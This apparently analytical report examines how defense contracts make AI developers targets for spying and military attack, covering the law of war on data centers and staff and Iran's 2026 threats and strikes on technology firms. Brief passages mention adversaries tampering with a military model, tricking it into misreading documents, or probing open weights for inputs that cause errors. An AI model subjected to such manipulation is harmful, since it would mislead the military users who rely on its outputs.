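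In March The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification." By then Defense Secretary Hegseth's six-month period for replacing Claude had begun. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the court's account of the hosting arrangement, under which Anthropic could not see what the military did with its model.

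Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* treats the use of Claude in both operations as fact. The official record confirms only that Claude was in warfighting systems. In a March 2 memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" at a time of active military operations, but the memo doesn't name an operation or explain what Claude did.

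Some other uses would attract more specialized spies. Anthropic lists software engineering for offensive and defensive cyber operations among Claude's defense applications. By January 2026 its usage policy for the Pentagon's contractors allowed offensive cyber operations, which its commercial policy did not. OpenAI has been deploying models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, partly to support "national security readiness." The software company Applied Intuition planned to use an OpenAI model in its entry to a Pentagon drone-swarm contest. The model would turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for the drones.

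### Relying on one model

In early 2026, Claude was still the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI's Grok had approval for classified systems by March 2026, according to Toh and Ayoub, but everyday use came much later. In September, Michael said that whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model." He said he worried that the model might fall behind its competitors.

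Because only one model was in use, an enemy who tampered with it or tricked it into misreading a document could affect every classified task that depended on it. Anthropic was therefore also a single point of failure, meaning one part whose loss can stop the whole system.

However, the Pentagon's copies of Claude ran on other companies' platforms and didn't need Anthropic to keep working, so an attack on Anthropic's offices or computers would not have switched them off. To cut officers off during a battle, an attacker would have had to disable those platforms. An attack on Anthropic would mostly have stopped new versions and technical help, which matter over months.

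The Pentagon's break with Anthropic supports this. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran after designating the company a supply-chain risk. The military's copies kept running while the two sides prepared to meet in court.

OpenAI's setup may be easier to disrupt by attacking the developer, because OpenAI runs some of the software around the model. How much easier depends on whether the model would keep working if OpenAI's part of the system failed, which no public document shows. The Pentagon now has both ChatGPT and Grok on Maven, which makes sabotaging either of them less rewarding. Having both deters spying less than sabotage, because more companies now employ people who know how Maven uses AI.

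### An inventory of what there is to take

The table sets out what an attacker might want, where it is, and whether it would be there without the defense work.

| Asset | Who holds it | On whose network | Without the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and the host of the military copy | The developer's own or rented servers, and a classified cloud | The weights would exist, but not the military copy |
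| Military-tuned versions | The developer that trained them, and the host | The same places as the weights | Probably not |
| Mission data: prompts, documents and answers | The Pentagon and its contractors. Anthropic could not see the prompts, and OpenAI's access is unclear | Government and contractor networks | The documents would exist, but not the record of what people asked |
| Test datasets and briefings | The Pentagon, and developers that receive them | Government networks, and possibly approved company systems | The Pentagon might have them, but the developer would not |
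| Integration details | The Pentagon, contractors such as Palantir, and engineers who work on the connections | Mostly government and contractor networks | No |
| Staff knowledge | Current and former employees | None | Technical knowledge would exist, but little knowledge of military operations |
| Future plans | The developer holds its own, and each side may learn some of the other's | Both sides' networks | The plans would exist, but the other side would not have them |

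The weights are probably the most valuable item in the table, but a state without the computers to run them would get more from the military information.

A military-tuned version falls somewhere in between. Anthropic built Claude Gov using feedback from national security agencies, which asked for better handling of classified information, skill in critical languages and analysis of cybersecurity data. Claude Gov is also less likely than the ordinary Claude to refuse military requests. A state that already had the ordinary weights could probably train away many of the refusals itself, so stealing the tuned version would save it work but might not give it much new capability. The state might learn more from the choice of languages, from which it could infer where the agencies are focusing.

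Organizations other than the developer hold much of what is on the list. A spy who wanted the questions that officers put to Claude would have done better to attack Palantir or the Pentagon than Anthropic. Some of the danger from an AI contract therefore falls on the companies that host and connect the model. When a developer only hands over a copy, as Anthropic did, the contract mainly gives attackers new reasons to target the tuned model, any test data and briefings the developer receives, and what its employees know, along with a chance to tamper with the next version. The contract gives them considerably more reason to target the developer if its engineers also work at military headquarters and it updates software on the classified network, as OpenAI's agreement allows.

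### Meta and the value of open weights

Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, a foreign army can study the same files that an American contractor starts from. It could look for inputs that cause errors in the model and might also work on the version the contractor has adapted for military use. To do the same research on a closed model, an attacker would have to steal the weights or send suspicious-looking questions to the company's own service.

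The adapted version of Llama may well be secret, but Meta doesn't necessarily have a copy. A contractor can download Llama, train it further on military data and install it on a classified network without sending anything back to Meta. The valuable items would then be the military data, the adapted weights and the details of how the model connects to other systems, and a spy would look for them at the contractor or the Pentagon.

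Meta's headset work with Anduril could give spies a better reason to target Meta itself. The headsets are meant to improve soldiers' perception and their control of autonomous machines, according to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*. Anduril has separately taken over the Army's main headset program, a contract worth up to $22 billion when the Army first awarded it to Microsoft. The latest prototypes in that program use AI to detect, track and classify objects around the soldier.

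An enemy who obtained the designs of such a headset might learn what its sensors miss, how to jam its connections, or how to make it label a real threat as harmless. The Llama files contain none of this information, so the headset work would give a hostile army something new to steal even if Meta had published every model it ever trained.

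## When the law treats an AI company as a military target

A defense contract gives an enemy new reasons to target a developer, but whether the enemy may lawfully do so depends on the method. International law barely regulates peacetime spying. It does have detailed rules for wartime attacks, which apply to particular buildings and people rather than to companies.

### Spying and the line around trade secrets

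A state does not have to show that a company is a "legitimate target" before spying on it in peacetime. No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general, and lawyers still argue about whether hacking computers in another country violates that country's sovereignty. Governments mostly expect one another to spy. In September 2015 President Obama said he understood the "traditional intelligence-gathering functions that all states, including us, engage in," according to a White House (2015) transcript.

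He called stealing companies' trade secrets "fundamentally different." The United States had written that distinction into its own rules a year earlier. Presidential Policy Directive 28, published as the White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), lets American agencies collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, not to give American companies a competitive advantage. President Biden withdrew part of the directive in the White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022), but the White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), which he signed the same day, repeats the rule on trade secrets.

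China accepted a similar limit on September 25, 2015. In the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "for commercial advantage." Xi, through his interpreter, ruled out "online theft of intellectual properties" without mentioning commercial advantage. The formal wording in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* applies only to theft for competitive advantage, so it does not cover theft for military purposes. The agreement was also political, and no court could enforce it.

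Defense work matters here because the American rule depends on why a state wants the information. The 2022 order allows American agencies to spy in order to understand the capabilities of a foreign military or an organization acting on its behalf. If the Chinese army used a Chinese company's model to choose targets, the order would clearly allow American agencies to spy on that company to learn how the model worked and where it failed. The order gives China no rights, but it shows what the United States regards as ordinary spying, so the United States would look inconsistent if it called the same operation by China against OpenAI illegitimate.

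A defense contract strengthens the claim that a theft had a national security purpose, but more for some assets than for others. Test datasets and the questions that officers type into a model are plainly military information. Stealing the weights could serve a national security purpose, a commercial one, or both. If the Chinese army copied them to plan operations, the purpose would be national security, but giving them to a Chinese chatbot company to undercut OpenAI's prices would be the commercial theft that the 2015 understanding ruled out. A model that can break into well-defended networks concerns every government's security, even if its developer has never had a military customer. A spy service could therefore claim a national security purpose for stealing it without a contract, though a contract makes the claim easier to believe.

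Obama promised to do everything he could to stop China from getting state secrets, but said he understood that it would keep trying. He did, however, threaten countermeasures over commercial theft. If later presidents think the same way, they will probably retaliate less when a developer loses military data to China than when its designs end up with a Chinese competitor. The difference may be small, since the United States has rarely punished either kind of theft harshly.

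The companies can fairly reply that the theft remains a crime under national law. American law punishes the theft of trade secrets, with a heavier maximum sentence if the thief means to benefit a foreign government, and makes no exception for secrets that belong to a military supplier. Taking classified information breaks further laws. An engineer who copies OpenAI's weights for a foreign intelligence service risks prison with or without the Pentagon contract. But criminal law mostly deters people American police can arrest, so an intelligence officer hacking from abroad has little to fear from it.

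### What makes an object a lawful target

Article 52's test applies only during an armed conflict. If a state launched a missile strike on an American data center in peacetime, the first question would be whether it had any right to use force.

Once there is a war, the object must meet both parts of the test, effective contribution and definite military advantage. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol that contains Article 52, but the test still binds them as customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls the definition universally accepted, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual uses it.

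An object can make its contribution through its "nature, location, purpose or use." A tank qualifies by its nature, and a mountain pass might qualify by its location. A data center could qualify by its use, meaning what it does now, or its purpose, meaning what it will do later. According to Just Security, a contract between Amazon and the military is not enough, because the object attacked must itself be serving the military or be certain to do so in the future. The Pentagon could therefore sign a $200 million agreement with a developer without making any of the developer's buildings a lawful target.

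A building that serves the military meets the first part of the test fairly easily. Storing intelligence, supporting the planning of operations or running military AI would be enough, but storing personnel files on civilian employees with no connection to military work, such as park rangers, would not. Lawyers disagree about cases in between. The Pentagon's manual says the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate," whereas a study group of the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, requires a close connection between the object and the fighting.

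The second part is harder for the attacker to meet. The advantage must be concrete when the attack takes place, though it need not be immediate, and a merely possible benefit is not enough. If an army keeps the same data in five places, destroying one copy may achieve very little. Just Security still counts that as a definite, though limited, advantage. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, likewise holds that backups should not affect whether the advantage is definite. If they are right, the Pentagon can't make a server hall immune from attack by having Grok ready to replace ChatGPT. The spare model would matter later, when the attacker has to weigh the smaller military gain against the harm to civilians.

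Under the prevailing rule, an object counts as civilian when its status is in doubt. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders must presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. An attacker therefore needs that information before bombing a data center.

This presumption should protect most of a developer's rented computers, because outsiders can rarely tell which building runs which customer's work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out that cloud companies don't publish lists of clients or where they keep their data, and that they can move work between sites. But *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises technology companies to publicize the civilian nature of their facilities, and this secrecy can make that harder. A developer that is not allowed to disclose where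 its classified work runs will have trouble convincing an enemy that a particular site doesn't host it.

### The American "war-sustaining" view

The Pentagon's manual interprets "military action" more broadly than many other governments and scholars do. It accepts attacks on objects that help an enemy sustain a war, as well as those that help it fight. Defenders of this interpretation often cite the American Civil War, in which the Union destroyed Confederate cotton because cotton sales paid for weapons. In 2015 the United States acted on similar reasoning when it bombed oil facilities and tanker trucks that earned money for the Islamic State. On this view, an army may depend on a source of money as much as on a munitions factory, and destroying that source may kill fewer people than fighting the army it funds.

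The main objection is that oil sales are too remote from the fighting. Someone has to sell the oil, the government has to spend the proceeds on weapons, and soldiers have to use them. The same reasoning could also make most of a country's economy a target, because almost every profitable company pays taxes and taxes pay for armies. The Red Cross and many scholars reject the American view for these reasons. The wording of Article 52 fits their position better, since it refers to "military action" and not to the war effort in general.

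The broad view could be dangerous for AI companies. An enemy of the United States could argue that AI companies support the economy that pays for the American military, or that their models keep its weapons factories productive. The US government would have difficulty objecting, because it has used the same reasoning itself. However, this argument depends on a company's sales and its importance to the economy, and the company would have both without a defense contract. The more broadly a state defines a military objective, the less defense work affects whether a developer's property qualifies.

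### Buildings that serve soldiers and civilians

A data center that helps an army may also serve banks and hospitals. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A separate rule requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm when the civilian and military parts are in the same building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so an attacker does not have to count the destruction of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose interpretations of the law of war are highly influential, would count those servers. It would also require the attacker to consider more precise methods, such as cutting off the army's access with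 a cyber operation or hitting only one part of the site.

Both camps count harm to people inside and nearby, as well as indirect harm that is foreseeable and serious enough. If losing a data center would stop a hospital from treating patients, the attacker has to consider that. Inconvenience, such as bank customers being unable to see their balances for a day, does not count. The disruption can still be enormous. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) cites a 2021 fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline.

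The American position therefore gives American data centers less protection than the Red Cross's would. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told The Intercept (2026) that an enemy could target a center used "solely or primarily" for military purposes, including centers that support the Pentagon's cloud contract. "Primarily" is a stricter test than the usual reading of Article 52, under which a smaller military share could make the whole building an objective. The military share would matter more under the Red Cross's approach to proportionality, because an attacker would have to count everything else in the building.

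Governments must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, such as keeping military work away from civilian work. South Korea built a separate military data center, and when North Korea hacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon makes self-contained data centers that the Pentagon can place away from commercial ones. An army that has to share a building could at least avoid sharing it with hospitals and banks.

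Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), writing largely from within the ICRC, ask technology companies to separate their military work from their civilian work as far as they can. Hickey and colleagues doubt that many companies can currently do this, particularly when the government buys the same commercial product as everyone else. Much cloud computing separates customers by software but keeps them on the same physical machines, so a bomb aimed at the military's data would destroy civilian customers' data too. Separation makes a developer's other buildings safer, but it leaves the military building more exposed, because there are fewer civilians and less civilian property inside to weigh against attacking it.

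SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, says data centers should never count as lawful targets, but Article 52 contains no such exemption. SMEX also urges governments and companies to take precautions to keep data centers from becoming lawful targets, so it seems to concede that they could.

### A data center running a military model

Suppose the United States is at war, and its officers use ChatGPT on a classified cloud to sort intelligence and plan strikes. The building that runs the model would, through its use, make an effective contribution to military action. Disabling it would slow the officers down, at least until they switched to something else, which would give the enemy a definite military advantage. The building would therefore be a military objective, whether it belonged to OpenAI, Microsoft or the government. An attack on it would still have to satisfy the rules on proportionality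 and precautions to be lawful.

The answer is less clear for a platform like GenAI.mil if its users mostly fill out travel forms. Travel forms for soldiers going to war are more closely connected to the fighting than park rangers' personnel files, but destroying the servers might do little more than force users back to paper. An attacker would struggle to show a definite advantage from that alone.

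Many of the relevant buildings are probably in the United States. According to Just Security, the Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep its data there unless the data is on Pentagon premises or an official approves an exception. But distance slows responses, so armies want computing power near the fighting when time is short. A small installation at an overseas base may put a developer in more danger than its largest American data center, which few enemies could reach with a missile.

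### A training cluster with no military work

A cluster of computers training the next commercial version of Claude would be a civilian object even if the Pentagon had used the previous version in combat. According to Just Security, a facility must have a current or planned military use to be a military target. Having trained a model that was later used in a war is not enough, because destroying the facility afterward would not affect the copies the army already has.

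An attacker would have a better argument if the cluster were updating a model for use at the front, for instance by retraining it each week on new drone footage. It is harder to judge a cluster training a general model that the military will probably adopt in six months. Most of that model's users would be civilians, which weakens any comparison the attacker might draw with a weapons factory. Such a factory is a military objective even before its products reach the army, but the shells it makes have no civilian use. Unless military use of the model were nearly certain, the attacker would be relying on a speculative advantage, which the law excludes.

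The same problem would arise if a state struck a data center because it feared an unfinished model, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think possible. That fear would not by itself satisfy Article 52, however powerful a motive it might be. If the two countries were at peace, the strike would also need a justification under the general ban on the use of force.

### The company's headquarters

Most people at a developer's headquarters do civilian work, and the building is a civilian object. A facility clearance or a sales team that deals with the Pentagon does not change that. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* states that technology companies' property and employees are civilian by default, but that protection can end when a warring party uses particular infrastructure or services in a way that meets the test.

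How a company supplies its model affects whether its offices count as a military objective. The Pentagon's copies of Claude ran without Anthropic's help, so destroying the company's offices would at most have delayed the next version, which is a weak basis for treating them as an objective. OpenAI keeps control of the protective software around its classified model. If its staff ran part of that system from a secure room at headquarters during a war, the room would have a military use, and on the American view the enemy could treat the whole building as an objective if it could not attack the room separately. The hundreds of civilians in the building would still count in the proportionality assessment, and for most offices that would probably make a large bombing unlawful.

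### An engineer at a combatant command

OpenAI's agreement allows its engineers to work at combatant commands. The engineers are civilians, and an enemy may not attack a civilian directly except while that person takes a direct part in hostilities. Treaties don't define direct participation. Most lawyers start from guidance that the ICRC issued in 2009, which is influential but not binding and requires all three of the following:

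- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation.** The act must cause the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act must be to help one side in the conflict and hurt the other.

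The second criterion decides most cases involving engineers. The guidance counts identifying targets or analyzing tactical intelligence for attacking forces as direct participation, but not designing or producing weapons, which it treats as building up an army's capacity. An engineer who repairs a login system at a command therefore keeps full protection. An engineer who uses the model to find missile launchers for that night's strikes, and passes the results to the officers planning them, probably loses protection while doing so.

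Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) applies the criteria to Palantir's staff and finds that most of them remain protected. But it suggests that an engineer who helps operate Maven during a continuing campaign might be participating directly, even without knowing which strikes will follow. That seems too broad, because a bombing campaign can last for months, and if the whole campaign counts as the "specific operation," the requirement would exclude little of the technical support behind it.

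The American scholar Michael Schmitt would go further and ask how critical a person's work is to the use of force. He has argued that this could make some nuclear weapons scientists lawful targets. Applied to AI, his test might also make a lawful target of a leading researcher in San Francisco whose work greatly improved a targeting model, even if the researcher had never visited a military base. The majority view, shared by the ICRC, is that being indispensable is not enough to make someone a lawful target. Hickey and colleagues nonetheless warn that an aggressive enemy might argue that people who refine targeting models are directly participating in hostilities.

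An engineer can also fall into the Third Geneva Convention's category of civilians who accompany the armed forces with their permission, such as war correspondents and supply contractors. If captured, these civilians are entitled to be treated as prisoners of war. They remain civilians, so the enemy still may not target them unless they take a direct part in hostilities.

That protection helps an engineer less inside a military headquarters, because the headquarters is a military objective. An enemy that attacks it must count the engineer's expected death as civilian harm, but the deaths of a few contractors would rarely outweigh the advantage of destroying a command center. UNIDIR expects armies to need more company engineers near the front as they rely more on private technology. Rodenhäuser and colleagues recommend that states make civilians who work close to the fighting members of the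 armed forces, or at least tell them about the risks.

Bringing company employees into the armed forces makes their legal status clearer but removes their civilian protection. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, is also an Army Reserve officer. If he were on active duty in a war, he would be a lawful target because he was a soldier, whatever Meta was doing for the Pentagon. Meta has the smallest military role of the four main developers, yet one of its top executives could lose civilian protection more easily than an OpenAI engineer working at a military command.

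### What an enemy would actually attack

An AI developer's site becomes a military objective when the armed forces use it, or will almost certainly use it, in a way that helps them fight, and when disabling it would give the enemy a real advantage at that moment. A contract alone does not make the developer a military objective. A site that has become one can become civilian again when the military work there stops.

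These legal rules don't predict what a government will choose to hit. After Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, RUSI judged it highly unlikely that Iran had known whether American or Israeli forces used them. Its analysts thought Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life there and hurt companies that matter to the American stock market. Striking a data center with no military customers could have served those aims.

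## Threats and strikes against technology companies in the 2026 Iran war

Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel provides the most direct evidence of a state treating technology companies as targets because of their alleged military work. Iran threatened dozens of sites, hit a few of them, and usually gave its reasons. Those reasons match the companies' defense contracts only loosely, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared on Iran's two main target lists.

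### The first strikes on Amazon

The war began on February 28. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A nearby drone strike also damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Amazon first said "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one UAE site, and did not blame drones until March 2, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

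Amazon told customers that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and that the water used to fight the fires did further damage, according to a notice quoted in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. At the start of the war, the business software company Salesforce lost both data centers it used in the UAE (Stan, 2026, *UAE minister*). Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

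Iran's Fars News Agency later said that the strike on the Bahrain site was deliberate and was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). But Amazon said the drone had landed near the Bahrain building, not on it.

Iran said it attacked the centers to find out what they did for the American military. If so, it did not already know, and the law presumes that a building is civilian when there is doubt. RUSI suggests that Iran would have welcomed a visible effect on American or Israeli forces but probably wasn't counting on one. It is not publicly known whether there was any such effect. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim.

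### The list of 29 sites

On March 11, Tasnim published a list of "Iran's New Targets" covering 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Tasnim is a news agency with ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* counts six sites for IBM, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran’s crosshairs* (2026) quotes Tasnim as writing that as the war expands, "the scope of Iran's legitimate targets gradually widens."

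Desmarais (2026) explains in *'Enemy technology infrastructure'* that Tasnim mostly chose sites where a company developed AI or coordinated cloud services for the Middle East. Tasnim singled out only four offices, belonging to Oracle, IBM and Google, for allegedly providing infrastructure to "military entities." So even by Iran's account, direct service to a military was the specific reason for choosing only about one site in seven.

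The timing suggests that Tasnim's list was also part of Iran's response to a strike in Tehran the same day. The strike hit a data center linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Guard and the army, and disrupted their pay. According to United24 Media, an Iranian official said the enemy had left Iran free to target American and Israeli banks and economic centers in the region.

The target list may not have been a real military plan. Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026) points out that nobody has independently verified a formal targeting list, and that Iran's state-linked media sometimes publish threats for their symbolic value.

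### The list of 18 companies

By the end of March, the American and Israeli campaign had killed Iran's supreme leader, its defense minister and the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. On March 31 the Guard called American information technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets," according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026).

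The Guard named 18 companies. Most were large American technology firms: Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the software and data companies Palantir, Oracle and IBM, and the hardware makers Nvidia, Intel, Cisco, Dell and HP. Boeing, General Electric, JPMorgan and Tesla came from other industries. The last two were Spire Solutions and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. The Guard told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometer to evacuate. It said it would attack one company facility for every further assassination, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1.

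Amazon was not among the 18 companies. The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) includes Amazon, but its list has 19 names. The list in Ynet's *Iran threatens strikes on major US tech companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft* matches the one above.

On April 1, Iran struck an Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at the site (News On AIR, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard described the attack as its first action against "espionage" firms, in retaliation for assassinations (China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). It said it had destroyed the center as part of operations against seven American- and Israeli-linked sites (Ynet, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens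 more attacks*).

The Guard had therefore acted on its threat almost at once, but against a company it had left off the list. Reports differ on whether it also hit any of the 18 companies on the list. In early April TechSpot reported that Amazon had suffered the only reported damage to American companies since the threat. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* says Iranian missiles had also hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Oracle was on both lists, so if eWeek is right, Iran struck at least one company the Guard had named.

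### The threat to OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi

On April 3, Iran threatened OpenAI's Stargate facility. President Trump had threatened to strike Iran's civilian infrastructure, including its power plants, unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz. In a video, the Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari responded by promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of Israel's energy and communications infrastructure and of similar companies in the region "that have American shareholders," according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate*.

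The video then zoomed in on a patch of desert near Abu Dhabi that looked empty on Google Maps. A second image of the same place showed Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center that OpenAI is developing with partners including Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco.

This came close to naming OpenAI, but Zolfaghari's quoted threat did not mention the company or any military contract. OpenAI had signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon only five weeks earlier. His criterion was American ownership, which Stargate would have met even if OpenAI had never worked for the military.

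*Iran's Stargate Threat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes Iran's threat against the Stargate campus as serious because the Revolutionary Guard had already struck commercial data centers. A ceasefire followed within days, and Iran appears never to have hit the campus. As late as December 5, Landymore's *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (2026) described the centers Iran had struck as "non-AI."

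The threat may still have been expensive. Because of the war, the UAE was revising its plan in September for the 5-gigawatt AI campus that includes Stargate, according to six people quoted in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country now wants a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one campus of ten square miles. The UAE's AI minister also said that the country would stop advertising where its data centers are.

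### Later threats

On July 21 the Guard said it had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's main infrastructure in Bahrain. It described the attack as retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). It also justified the attack by saying that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*.

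BTW Media reported that Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed the attack. Satellite images showed extensive damage at the site, but some of it may date from the spring. Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline, which makes the military reason for the attack harder to believe. Another strike might have delayed repairs but could hardly have interrupted much military work there.

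By autumn, Iran was openly threatening economic harm. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, warned in October that Iran would respond to another attack by targeting American technology assets across the region, including AI sites, according to Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets, including data centers* (2026). On November 30 he told CNN that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He said Iran had a list of American economic targets in the region, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad*.

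"This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers," Rezaei added, which implies that Iran had not done so before. His prediction of a stock market crash is doubtful. Stephen N R notes in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence and that the United States should have about half of the world's data center market by 2030. Few of those data centers are near Iran. But an attack could still destroy OpenAI's most exposed site without crashing the market.

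### Comparing the lists with the contracts

If Iran had chosen companies because of their American defense work, its lists should have included those with the most relevant contracts. The table compares the lists with defense work under way or agreed by the end of March 2026.

| Company | Tasnim, March 11 | Guard, March 31 | American defense work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Pentagon cloud contract, and servers that run Claude for the military |
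| Google | Yes | Yes | Pentagon cloud contract and a 2025 AI award |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Pentagon cloud contract |
| Oracle | Yes | Yes | Pentagon cloud contract and an $88 million Air Force award |
| Palantir | Yes | Yes | The Maven battlefield software |
| Meta | No | Yes | Soldiers' headsets with Anduril, and Llama available for military use |
| Tesla | No | Yes | No obvious military role |
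| OpenAI | No | No | A 2025 AI award and a classified agreement |
| Anthropic | No | No | A 2025 AI award, and Claude on classified networks |
| xAI | No | No | A 2025 AI award and approval for classified systems |

The lists match the Pentagon's cloud contractors fairly well. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. Tasnim listed sites belonging to all four, and the Guard named three of them.

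Contracts for AI models poorly explain which companies Iran listed. Of the four companies that won the Pentagon's AI awards in 2025, Iran listed only Google, which also has the cloud contract and offices in Israel. It left out OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, although the Guard named Musk's car company, Tesla. The Guard also named Meta, which had the smallest military role of the main developers, and Boeing, but not Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter.

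Anthropic's absence from both lists is especially informative because several news organizations had reported by March 9 that Claude was used in the strikes on Iran. Anyone compiling either list could have read those reports. On March 31 the Guard accused AI companies of helping to find people to kill, an accusation that would have fit Anthropic better than it fit Tesla or JPMorgan.

### Why Iran might have chosen these companies

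Range probably explains much of the difference. All 29 sites Tasnim listed were within reach of Iranian missiles and drones. Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies such as Amazon, so an attacker who wanted to stop Claude from running in the Gulf would have to bomb another company's building. OpenAI received a specific threat in the one place where it had a huge site within range. Data centers are also easy to disable from the air, because cooling equipment often stands outside and losing some of it can take the whole center offline.

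American ownership, or at least a close connection with the United States, seems to have mattered a great deal. Alibaba and other Chinese companies also have data centers in the Gulf, but none of them appeared on either list, so range can't be the whole explanation.

Ties to Israel are harder to separate from American defense work because many of the companies have both. Amazon and Google have shared a $1.2 billion Israeli government cloud contract, Project Nimbus, since 2021. A 2025 report by the United Nations rapporteur Francesca Albanese described Microsoft as giving Israel wide access to its technology and alleged that IBM had trained Israeli military and intelligence staff. According to CSIS, Iran called the 29 sites "legitimate" targets associated with Israel. The Israeli contracts could explain much of the apparent match between these targets and the Pentagon's cloud suppliers.

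Iran may also have wanted to punish the Gulf states. In the Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, a researcher suggests that the sites Amazon lost may have had no American military work on them, and that the attack could have been a way to punish the UAE for its ties to Washington. G42's place on the second list supports this explanation, since the UAE has built its AI ambitions around the company. The Gulf states' investment plans support it too. They have pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investments with the United States, according to Goldman, and that money depends partly on the region seeming safe.

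Publicity was surely also a motive. Announcing a deadline and telling staff to go home does little to help destroy an office, but it can draw headlines and make investors nervous. Apple and Tesla attract more attention than a little-known defense supplier.

Iran's changing explanations for attacking Amazon in Bahrain are the best reason not to take its stated criteria literally. In March it said it was finding out what the site did for the military. In April it cited assassinations, and in July it cited a nuclear plant and Amazon's work for military intelligence. Amazon's business in Bahrain may not have changed between these attacks.

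The threats also tended to follow damage to something similar in Iran. Tasnim's list appeared the day the bank's data center was struck, and Zolfaghari threatened to attack energy and technology sites if the United States hit Iranian power plants. In late March the Guard said it had struck two factories in the UAE and Bahrain after attacks on Iranian industry, and described the factories as associated with the American military and aerospace industries, according to Tasnim News Agency (2026). Iran probably chose its targets mainly from American-linked property within reach, often in response to a particular attack, and cited military work when that helped justify the choice.

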